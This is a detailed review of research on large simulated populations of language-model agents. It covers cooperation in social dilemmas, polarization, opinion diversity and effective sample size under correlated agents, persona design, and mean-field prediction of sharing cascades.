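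A small test can mislead when strategies require near-perfect cooperation. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies were closest to the rule "cooperate if all three others did last time", while those of the other two models were closest to "cooperate if at least one did". If each player has a 2% chance of defecting in a given round, all 4 players in a small group will cooperate 92% of the time, but all 64 in a large group will do so only 27% of the time. This may not explain what went wrong in the common pool game, where the strategies mostly responded to how much of the resource was left.

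Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of a user who was earning more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with collective strategies, groups of 4 | Users with collective strategies, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
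| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The population had 512 users in both cases, so the difference came from the number of users who play together, not from $N$. The rules of the game explain part of this difference. In a group of 4, a player who contributes one unit to the public good gets half a unit back. In a group of 64, the player gets back only 0.03 units, although the contribution is just as valuable to the group as a whole. Individual players therefore lose more by contributing in a larger group, and the same would be true for people.

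Small groups also favor cooperation because it needs some groups that, by chance, contain only cooperators. If 40% of users have collective strategies, about 1 in 40 groups of 4 will consist entirely of such users. Their members can earn a lot, and others will copy them. Chance differences average out in larger groups, which makes the naming game predictable but also means that a group of 64 will practically never consist entirely of such users. Selfish players are therefore almost always there to earn more than the cooperators around them.

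The exact figures depend on how strongly users favour higher earners, but larger groups had a greater risk of poor outcomes at every setting tested. The study did not include reputation, punishment or communication, all of which could support cooperation in practice.

### Free text, networks and mixed models

The agents that De Marzo and Flint studied exchange a single letter or word, and the programs in the social dilemmas exchange nothing. Experiments in which agents exchange real arguments exist only for much smaller groups. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer had agents choose a whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number and wrote a short justification for all the others to read. A run succeeded if the agents stopped within 50 rounds and all held the same number, which had to be one of the starting proposals. The success rate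 fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16, and most of the groups that failed ran out of time.

However, larger groups had a harder problem to solve because adding agents also added options. Four random starting numbers are nearly always all different, while 16 include about 14 different numbers. The models were small versions of Qwen3, and the choice of model mattered more than group size. Across all group sizes, the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the 8-billion-parameter version in 15.8%.

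In the basic naming game, any agent can meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran the same tables of word choices on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network, although sparse networks could slow consensus up to twelvefold.

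The lack of research on populations that mix models is a larger gap. De Marzo, Flint and their colleagues used a single model in each population. Willis and colleagues let three models play together, but only through programs written in advance. If half of a naming-game population ran on GPT-4o and half on QwQ-32B, one half would tend towards "his" and the other towards "her". Flint and colleagues' equation could be extended to two kinds of agent, but we can't predict from the results for each model alone which word the population would settle on, if either.

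## Do larger simulated populations become more polarized?

Polarization can mean that a group shifts to a more extreme position or that a population splits into opposed camps, and either can happen without the other. If discussion makes a cautious group very cautious, for example, its members may agree more than before. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured either kind of polarization at several population sizes while keeping the rest of the simulation the same. But existing experiments show what makes agents polarize, and some of those causes depend on population size.

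### Measuring shifts and splits

Suppose each agent has an opinion $x_i$ between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly for). If $\bar{x}_0$ is the group's average at the start and $\bar{x}_T$ its average at the end, two simple measures are

$$\text{shift} = \text{sign}(\bar{x}_0)\,(\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_0), \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The shift is positive if the group moves further towards the side it started on. The spread is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the agents are at each extreme.

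| Opinions of 100 agents | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 at −0.8 and 50 at 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Evenly distributed from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Opinions shift by 0.5 between the first and second rows but do not split. In the last row, they are fairly spread out but do not form camps, so a researcher also needs to check whether they form two peaks.

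Camps can also appear in who follows whom. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, measure this with the E-I index:

$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL}$$

$EL$ is the number of ties between the two parties and $IL$ the number within them. The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party, and about 0 if two equally large parties connect at random. Another common measure, modularity, is high when a network consists of tight clusters with few ties between them.

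Adding more agents of the same kind only makes these measures less noisy, so a steady rise with $N$ would mean the agents' behaviour or surroundings had changed.

### A cautious group becomes more cautious

Yang and colleagues tested for a shift among the 196 OASIS agents modelled on real X users. One agent posted a dilemma about Helen, a successful writer of westerns with an idea for a more ambitious novel that could greatly improve her career or take a lot of time and effort for nothing. The researchers prompted the agents to start with cautious views, then let them discuss the dilemma for 80 time steps, or four simulated hours. Every ten steps, they asked the agents what Helen should do, and GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with the initial ones. It rated the advice as increasingly conservative, especially when the agents ran on an uncensored model, which lacks the usual safety guardrails.

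The judge may have been responding partly to style. It was instructed to pick the more extreme of two answers, or to answer "neutral" if their tone did not obviously differ. Yang and colleagues note that the uncensored model used more phrases like "always better". An agent that first recommends sticking to westerns and later calls this "always better" is giving the same advice more bluntly.

The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that answered the questions without discussion. Agents can see their own earlier actions and reasons, so their views might have hardened without hearing from anyone else. Because the agents all started out cautious, the test wasn't designed to show a split.

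Yang and colleagues then ran the same discussion for 30 steps with 196, 10,196 and 100,196 agents, and collected advice from the same 196 agents each time. This design is nearly ideal for studying the effect of size, but they scored the answers only for helpfulness and variety. Both increased with $N$, which is weak evidence about polarization. If anything, advice that considers both options seems more likely to score well on the judge's criteria for helpfulness, such as completeness and depth. Judging how extreme these answers are would take only about 600 more model calls.

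### Arguments about gun control

Piao and colleagues started with agents on both sides of the gun control debate. When the agents discussed the issue with each other, 39% became more extreme and 33% more moderate. In a second version, agents received only persuasive messages that agreed with them, and 52% became more extreme. In a third, agents received only opposing messages, and 89% became more moderate while the other 11% changed sides.

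What the agents read clearly had a large effect. But in the third version, every agent moved toward the other side, which suggests that these agents are too easy to persuade to be a good model of people arguing about gun control. The percentages also measure how many agents moved, not how far, so we can't tell from them whether the two camps ended up further apart overall.

The platform is known for its 10,000 agents, but the account of this experiment doesn't include the number used. Other experiments in the same paper used hundreds of agents (on inflammatory messages) and 1,000 (on a hurricane). With 100 independent agents in each version, the difference between 39% and 52% could plausibly be due to chance, but with 1,000 in each it would be far too large to be.

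### When agents choose whom to follow

Opinions and networks can reinforce each other, because people who unfollow their opponents hear fewer opposing views. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated opinions and networks together and compared the results with real data. They took about 1,000 very active users from each of three datasets: tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, tweets about the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. At each of 2,000 steps, one random user read a few posts and wrote a new one. With probability $p$, the user also dropped one connection and chose a replacement.

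In the vaccine data, the error in modularity was 0.026 to 0.029 with the five language models, compared with 0.064 for a conventional equation-based model and 0.116 for random changes. But on Bluesky, the equation-based model came closer to the real tendency of like-minded users to connect. The best value of $p$ also differed between datasets, from 0.03 to 0.5, so someone simulating a new topic wouldn't know which value to use.

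Predicting changes of mind was harder. Among users who actually changed their stance, the language models predicted their new stance 34% to 46% of the time, while random guessing among the three possible stances would be right about a third of the time. The networks may have matched better partly because the simulation starts with the real network and each user acts only about twice. With $p = 0.03$, only about 60 connections change in the whole run.

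The simulated camps were also less stable than the real ones. With GPT-4o mini, the main communities in the vaccine network moved closer together over time, while the real communities stayed apart.

Gu and colleagues' measure of "stance polarization" can be misleading. It is the difference between the share of posts in favour and the share against, so it is 0 if the population is split 50–50 and 1 if everyone agrees. Recommending friends of friends raised this measure the most, which means opinion became more one-sided, not more divided.

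### Camps written into the prompt

Michailidis and colleagues found much stronger division on a simple imitation of Twitter. Larooij and Törnberg built it in 2025 to test whether changes to social media could reduce problems such as polarization. The 500 agents had personas based on answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. At each step, an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it saw a short biography of the post's author and decided whether to follow them.

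One of the platform's interventions fills half the feed with posts chosen by an algorithm that favours the opposing party. Even with this feed, almost no ties formed between the parties. The results were similar with a chronological feed.

The researchers then kept the platform unchanged and removed details from the personas, first the lists of people and groups the agent loves or hates, then its party, and finally its past vote. Agents kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues they cared about. With all three details removed, the share of ties between parties came close to the 21.5% found among US legislators on Twitter (an E-I index of −0.57). Deleting the same information only from the public biographies made little difference, and adding a love or hatred of soccer to the personas didn't reduce political division.

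Much of the division therefore came from the agents' instructions and existed before they interacted. In a questionnaire before the simulation, agents with full personas showed a gap between warmth towards their own party and warmth towards the other that was about 15 points wider, on a 100-point scale, than among the people they were based on. A larger population wouldn't correct this, because an agent whose prompt makes it refuse to follow opponents will probably also refuse in a population of a million.

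The study also allows a small, unplanned comparison of population sizes. Three of the models ran with 500 agents for 5,000 steps, but GPT-5.4 mini was so expensive that the researchers used 200 agents and 2,000 steps. In both cases, agents acted ten times on average and always read ten posts. Michailidis and colleagues report consistent results across the models. This suggests that population size made little difference, but the range is narrow and the model changed along with the size.

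### Without strong partisans, agents tend to agree

Agents without such personas often end up agreeing. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 communities, normally of 32 agents, that discussed maths problems or political statements for eight rounds. Connections between agents were friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt kept messages from the two kinds of connection separate. Communities usually started with weak opinions and grew more committed. Some split into camps, but in the model the researchers fitted to the data, friendly connections pulled agents together more strongly than unfriendly ones pushed them apart, which favours consensus.

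Discussions of the political statements often moved opinion to the right. El and colleagues suggest that interaction amplifies biases in the underlying language models. Even a group with no clear initial leaning can therefore become more extreme in its opinions because its members share a model.

In a separate test by Gu and colleagues, most agents began with nearly neutral views on vaccines, and the outcome depended on the model. Agents on ChatGPT split into opposed clusters, while those on Gemini tended to agree in favour of vaccines. Gemini often wrote neutral or even supportive posts when the prompt asked for strong opposition. If a model doesn't produce arguments for one side, adding more agents can't create a camp on that side.

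According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks of agents drift towards consensus unless researchers induce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing views. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which debates also ended in agreement. That study attributed the agreement to an imbalance between accepting and rejecting other positions, rather than to flattery. But *Agent-based Modeling* cites another study in which thousands of agents formed their own network and did polarize. This shows that a large population can polarize, but a smaller one with the same design might have polarized too.

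### How size could create or dissolve camps

A large enough population could become divided even if its agents always come to agree with their neighbours. Suppose the agents live on a square grid and talk only to the four agents next to them. In eight rounds, an opinion can reach at most 144 others, which would cover nearly all of a community of 32 but under 0.5% of a population of 32,000. Distant regions could settle on different sides by chance, so the population would look polarized although almost everyone agreed with the agents around them. A strong shared bias in the model would make this less likely by pushing every region to the same side.

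A recommender could have a similar effect because a larger population gives it more posts to choose from. If the opinions in posts are evenly distributed from −1 to 1, the ten posts closest to a moderate reader's view will be within about 0.1 of it when there are 100 posts, and within about 0.001 when there are 10,000. Both feeds are full of like-minded posts, so the effect of population size would probably level off early for readers with common views.

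Population size matters more for rare views. If one agent in 1,000 holds an extreme belief, a population of 500 will usually contain at most one agent who holds it, while a population of a million will contain about 1,000. Only the larger population has enough believers for the recommender to bring together into a community. The overall spread of opinion would hardly change, because the group is just 0.1% of the population, so a researcher would have to look for small clusters directly.

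Size could also weaken polarization that depends on personal trust. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana et al., 2026) simulates agents that follow a mathematical learning rule instead of a language model. Each agent tracks its trust in every other agent, gives more trust to those who agree with it, and moves away from the opinions of those it distrusts. Populations of 100 split into two camps without any prejudice between groups. The rule seems relevant to language models, since a model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in about 95% of 550 measurements.

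Building such trust takes repeated contact. In some of Caticha and colleagues' runs, each of 40 agents heard from every other agent at least 500 times, which means each received at least 19,500 messages. If an agent received that many messages from random members of a population of a million, nearly all would come from agents it had not heard from before, so camps based on personal trust would have little chance to form. Agents could still judge strangers by a label, such as a party. Caticha and colleagues found that when bias in favour of one's own group is widespread, camps can divide along even a meaningless label.

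### A fair comparison across sizes

To find out which of these effects matters, researchers could simulate 500, 5,000 and 50,000 agents on the same model, with the same mix of personas. Each agent would start with 20 connections, read ten posts at a time and act ten times. If researchers instead fixed the total number of actions, agents in larger populations would have less time to change their minds, so size would seem to reduce polarization. Feed length would also need to stay constant across populations. Michailidis and colleagues cite an audit by Ye and colleagues (2026) in which feed size could strengthen echo chambers, while the length of agents' memory did not.

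The largest run would need 500,000 activations, somewhat fewer than OASIS's million-agent run. The researchers could do every run twice, first with a recommender that searches all posts and then with a recommender that searches only 500 random posts. If polarization increased with $N$ only when the recommender searched all posts, the wider choice of posts would be the likely cause. A group of agents that answered the same questions without seeing any posts would show how much of the polarization came from the personas and the model.

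This design varies the network's size but not its shape, although the two may interact. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) notes that earlier research has mostly treated them separately. In a network with many long-distance ties, for example, opinions would spread much faster than on a grid, and separate regions would be less likely to settle on different sides.

Zheng and colleagues' full simulations of reactions to a gas attack may already provide suitable data. They used the same number of neighbours and rounds at every population size, and the runs with 3,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents also appear to have used the same model. Comparing those runs could show whether attitudes to the government became more extreme or more divided as the population grew.

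## How much diversity does a million agents on one model contain?

The claim that larger populations produce more diverse opinions comes from Yang and colleagues' discussion of Helen's career dilemma. The same 196 agents gave advice in populations of three sizes. In the larger populations, their answers spread out more on a two-dimensional map of text embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together), and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers more helpful. The researchers compared 196 answers from each population, so sample size did not favor the larger ones.

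But the runs differed in the makeup of their populations as well as in size. In the smallest, all 196 agents represented real X users. In the run with 10,196 agents, a language model had invented about 98% of the population, so the 196 agents also read posts by invented users.

### Varied wording and varied opinion

A map of embeddings can mislead even about a simple pattern. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) mapped 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models, and reported two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Its two-dimensional maps captured only 25–41% of the variation, and methods that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the topic and method. Yang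 and colleagues used different mapping software, but any two-dimensional map leaves out much of the structure.

The full embeddings also mix ideas with wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective number of directions in which the answers varied rose from 44 to 120. A language model then sorted the answers by their core idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. (The model also couldn't classify about twice as many of the answers as before, so this count is rough.)

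The same could have happened with Helen. An agent in a large population has more posts to echo, so 196 agents could find many new ways of telling her to stick to westerns. A better test would count how many agents recommend westerns, how many recommend the novel and how many recommend a compromise.

The helpfulness rating doesn't show whether the agents differ, because 196 agents could all give the same excellent advice. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that such ratings can reward a plausible story rather than realistic behaviour. Jiang and colleagues found that model judges matched human ratings less well on answers that divided human raters, and those answers matter most in a study of diversity.

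### How alike are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

That last comparison makes the answers look more alike than they are, because two texts on the same subject share many words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas clearly differ, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. In the newer set of metaphors, 80.5%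 of the answers mentioned a river. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a matched set of human answers to show whether people would vary more.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) compares two models' survey answers with those of the people they simulated. The researchers built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as these people. The table shows the variance of the answers, with the total human variance set to 1. The total and the remainder for each model are calculated from the published figures.

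| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance among people with the same persona | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Effective dimensions across the 15 questions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Simulated people with the same profile disagree with each other far less than real people do. A researcher who checked only the overall spread would see little wrong, because Gemini's total is close to the human one. The last row shows the number of independent patterns in the answers. It would be 15 if the answers to different questions were unrelated, and 1 if a single left-to-right scale determined them all.

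*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same problem with three models and three American surveys. Simulated voters' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Most real voters hold some views that don't fit their party, but simulated voters mostly follow the party line.

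*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) suggests that diversity is lost because models aim for the answer most likely to be right. If 60% of a group supports a policy, "support" is the best guess for each member, so a simulated group made of best guesses would support it unanimously.

### What correlated agents are worth

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how many people would agree with a statement. If the agents' errors are independent, they cancel out as the population grows. If the agents share a model, some of the error is common to all of them and doesn't cancel. Let each agent's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The variance of the population's average $\bar{x}$ adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

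$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

For large $N$, it approaches $1/\rho$.

| Average correlation | 25 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
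| 0.001 | 24 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.05, the first 361 agents are worth 19 independent ones, and the other 999,639 add one more.

The correlation here describes errors that agents share across many questions, so repeated runs won't necessarily vary as much as polls of 20 people. If real opinion is evenly split but the model's personas agree with the statement 61% of the time, a million separate agents will report almost exactly 61% in every run. The result looks precise but is wrong by 11 percentage points, the typical error of a poll of 20 people.

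Researchers could therefore estimate $\rho$ by asking a very large population of agents many questions with known human answers. If the agents' averages typically missed the human averages by 10 percentage points on evenly split questions, $\rho$ would be 0.04 and the population would be worth 25 people. If they missed by 5 points, it would be worth 100. No published study seems to have done this for a million-agent simulation, so $\rho = 0.05$ is only an illustration.

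Correlations measured on other tasks are much higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of the same item by one model carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Personas should lower the correlation, since agents with different personas get different prompts.

### When the formula misleads

An average correlation can hide large differences between topics. Suppose the agents' errors are uncorrelated on nine topics out of ten and have a correlation of 0.5 on the tenth. The average correlation is 0.05, which suggests that the population is equivalent to 20 independent people. But a million agents would be equivalent to a million independent people on nine of the topics and only two on the tenth.

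The formula also treats $\rho$ as fixed, but interaction can change it. For *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna had groups of up to 30 agents solve difficult arithmetic problems and then revise their answers twice. When each agent saw only its own earlier answer, 30 agents produced about as much variety as six equally common answers. When they saw each other's answers, the figure fell to 1.8. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed almost completely before any discussion, so debate had little variety to remove. (Agents can also agree on exam questions because they are right, so these numbers don't carry over directly to opinions.)

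In the arithmetic test without debate, the correlation fell as the group grew, roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.25}$. The effective number of independent agents then has no fixed ceiling, but it grows very slowly. If the trend continued far beyond the 30 agents tested, a million agents would count as about 95 independent ones.

Interaction could also lower the correlation, for example if agents look for arguments that nobody has made yet or move away from the views of people they distrust.

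Effective sample size describes the precision of an average, not the range of opinions, which can widen as a population grows. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had 20 personas answer 100 questions on seven models, extracted the individual opinions and split the personas into four groups of five. Roughly three quarters of the kinds of opinion in each group appeared in none of the others, compared with about 30% from sampling noise alone. Yet going from 5 personas to 20 hardly changed the average distance between opinions. A larger population can therefore contain more unusual views while the typical pair of agents remains as similar as before.

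### Better personas

OASIS draws age, personality and profession independently, which produces too many students over 60. Drawing these traits together from real population data would correct that, but it would not make agents with similar profiles differ enough. The survey experiments already used the profiles of real people, with their natural correlations between traits, and the answers were still too uniform.

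*SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases its agents on real users' posts. Its pool has about 10 million users, 1.0 million from X and 9.2 million from Rednote, a Chinese social media site. Classifiers infer 15 traits for each user, including age, income, political party and personality. Researchers can then draw a sample whose mix of traits matches the population they want to study.

The pool is large, but the histories are short, averaging 30 posts per user on X and only 4.5 on Rednote. The inferred traits may also introduce stereotypes of their own if a classifier guesses someone's income from the way they write.

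For a simulation of the US presidential election, Zhang and colleagues had totals for each trait but not for every combination of traits. They used iterative proportional fitting, which starts with a table of all combinations and rescales it repeatedly until its totals match the known ones. The method keeps the associations between traits that are in the starting table but can't add new ones. If age and education are independent in the starting table, they will also be independent in the final population.

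They also tested agents' reactions to the release of ChatGPT, comparing a sample of agents with agents based on users who had discussed the news. Both groups answered through language models, so the comparison can't show whether the models made all the answers more alike.

In Yao's experiment, a one-sentence persona such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and on three models it reduced the variety. About 60 words of further demographic detail made almost no difference. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested whether personas make answers more accurate, using two models and over 70,000 answers from the World Values Survey. It found no clear overall improvement, and some of the largest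 distortions were in underrepresented groups.

Suchecki and Florès cite Peng and colleagues, who ran 19 studies with simulations of specific people built from detailed records. These records made the simulated people differ from each other somewhat more realistically, but their answers still had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the real individuals.

### Mixing models

Mixing models reduces the correlation that comes from agents sharing a model, which personas can't remove. Suppose agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.05 and agents on different models 0.02. A large population split equally among three models has an average correlation of 0.03, so it is worth 33 independent agents instead of 20. Ten models would raise this to 43, and no number of models could raise it above 50.

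Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams that combined three model families. On the hard multiple-choice questions, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, which raises the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 effective agents. Improvements were similar on the other two tasks, but all three still had a ceiling.

Models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent models.

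Mixing models also changes how a population behaves when its agents interact, but it doesn't always increase disagreement. The effect may depend as much on which models are mixed as on how many. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) reports that personas changed how individual agents updated their beliefs but had little effect on the population as a whole. Adding models with different specialist training had a much larger effect and increased consensus. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), by contrast, mixed groups reached agreement more slowly than groups on one model, and influence between the agents was uneven.

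### Randomness and lasting differences

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often. In Yao's experiment, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 barely changed the diversity of opinions. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with a method that filters out the least likely words, and 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Stronger randomness can make the correlations between issues look more realistic, but it does this by making each agent inconsistent. Bang and colleagues compared agents with people who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Higher temperature, backstories and instructions to hold mixed views left Qwen agents only 33–59% as consistent as these people. In a simulation over time, about twice as many opinions would seem to change as in reality.

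Noise can also raise the effective sample size without improving the estimate. On a numerical scale, adding enough independent noise to double the variance would cut a correlation of 0.05 to 0.025 and raise the ceiling on effective sample size from 20 to 40, but the shared error, $\sigma^2\rho$, would not change.

Bang and colleagues instead give agents lasting differences. Each agent gets a level of political engagement, a set of values and, on some issues, a departure from its party's usual position, such as being noticeably more liberal than most people with similar politics. Agents who rarely follow politics depart from the party line more often than highly engaged ones, as research on real voters suggests. The program then makes each agent's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published survey results for each party.

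On one survey with Qwen, the agents' answers on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as correlated as people's, close to the 1.06 for a second sample of people. The agents were 95% as consistent as people. When the researchers compared methods at the same level of consistency, their method reproduced the correlations best in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys, although its errors were still larger than those between two human samples. The improvement was only partial on GPT-6.1-Sol, a leading closed model that doesn't provide the answer probabilities that one step of the method needs.

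A program can draw these differences at random for a million agents without a million real histories. But the personas in this test only answered surveys, and discussion may reduce the differences. In Yao's experiment, the most detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when agents answered separately, but by only 15% when five of them talked as a group.

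## Can tests on single agents predict a large population?

Flint and colleagues ran the naming game from a table of a model's choices instead of live model calls. The method could work for any agent that can only meet a limited number of situations. To fill the table, researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times in each situation without it remembering earlier attempts, which they can't do with people. Unlike with archetypes, the table is complete before the run starts. Researchers can then use it to simulate a population of any size or, sometimes, to solve mean-field equations for the outcome.

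The method assumes that the table includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer. If the table leaves something out, each recorded probability is an average over different cases. An average measured in one population may be wrong for a larger one, where the cases occur in different proportions.

### Two contacts in ten, twenty in a hundred

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested the method on agents that decide whether to share a political post. All agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had no memory. The prompt described a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. It showed the post, stated how many of the accounts the user follows supported it (2 out of 10, for example) and asked for a yes or no.

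The researchers used three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third was a Barabási–Albert network, in which new agents link mostly to agents that already have many contacts. Most of its agents had three to five contacts, but the largest hub had 155.

A cascade starts with randomly chosen seed agents that have already shared the post. The program asks their contacts whether to share it, and asks an agent again whenever another of its contacts shares. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers. For almost every post and network, the researchers ran 100 cascades with live model calls at each of 12 seed fractions.

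Separately, they measured the response function $f(m,k)$, the probability that an agent shares when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of $m$ and $k$, or about two million times per post.

An agent shared with a probability of at most 0.01 when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The effect therefore depends on more than the fraction $m/k$. The table shows how many contacts must share before an agent is as likely to share as not. The ranges cover the four posts, and the last column is calculated from the second column.

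| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

As the number of contacts grows, the required fraction of them falls but the required number rises, so neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number describes these agents. Baumann and Starnini cite mixed evidence for people. The fraction of contacts that leads Skype users to adopt a service does not seem to depend on how many contacts they have, while well-connected Twitter users are less likely to share any given message.

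The wording of the post matters most when an agent has few contacts. After one of their three contacts had shared the post, agents shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" with probability 0.82. They shared the other three posts, two on migration and one on defunding the police, with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.23.

### From single answers to a cascade

An agent with several sharing contacts has had several chances to say yes. The probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is

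$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - f(j,k)\big)$$

For example, if an agent has a 0.1 probability of sharing each time one of its contacts shares, then after five contacts have shared, the agent will have shared with probability $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$.

Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared, and $\rho_0$ the fraction of seed agents. The mean-field equation is

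$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{\langle k\rangle}\,A(k,q)$$

Here $p_k$ is the fraction of agents with $k$ contacts and $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of contacts. $A(k,q)$ is the average of $F(m,k)$ if each of the agent's other $k-1$ contacts has shared with probability $q$. The factor $k$ gives more weight to agents with many contacts, because a random link is 20 times as likely to lead to a particular agent with 100 contacts as to one with 5. The program starts from $q=0$ and recalculates $q$ until it stops changing. At the tipping point, a slightly larger $\rho_0$ makes the solution jump from a small cascade to one that reaches most of the network.

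These predictions closely matched the live populations, including their tipping points. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier in the live runs than predicted, for unclear reasons. The close match is unsurprising, because the live agents received exactly the prompts used for the measurements. Simpler response functions predicted the live runs badly, which is a more informative result.

The next table gives the average difference between the cascade sizes predicted by each simpler function and those predicted by the full function. The differences are in percentage points of the population, averaged here over the four posts.

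| Response given to every agent | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average by fraction, each number of contacts counted equally | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| Average by fraction, weighted by number of agents | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Measured at 155 contacts, applied by fraction | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| Measured at 155 contacts, applied by number | 29 | 48 | 59 |

The last two rows imitate a test in one large group where everyone sees everyone else, as when De Marzo and colleagues measured majority-following. An agent with 155 contacts shares the post once roughly a tenth of them have. If the same fraction applies to an agent with four contacts, one sharer is more than enough, and even the smallest seed spreads the post through the whole network. If the agent instead needs the same number of sharers, four contacts can never be enough, and the post hardly spreads.

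The equal-count average in the first row is a fairly weak baseline. On the Barabási–Albert network, only 11% of agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94% of that average. Weighting by the number of agents more than halves the error on this network and weakens the evidence that uneven networks are harder to predict. When the researchers gradually made networks more uneven while keeping the average number of contacts fixed, the error grew in all 16 tests for the equal-count average and in 11 for the weighted average, and neither average was reliable.

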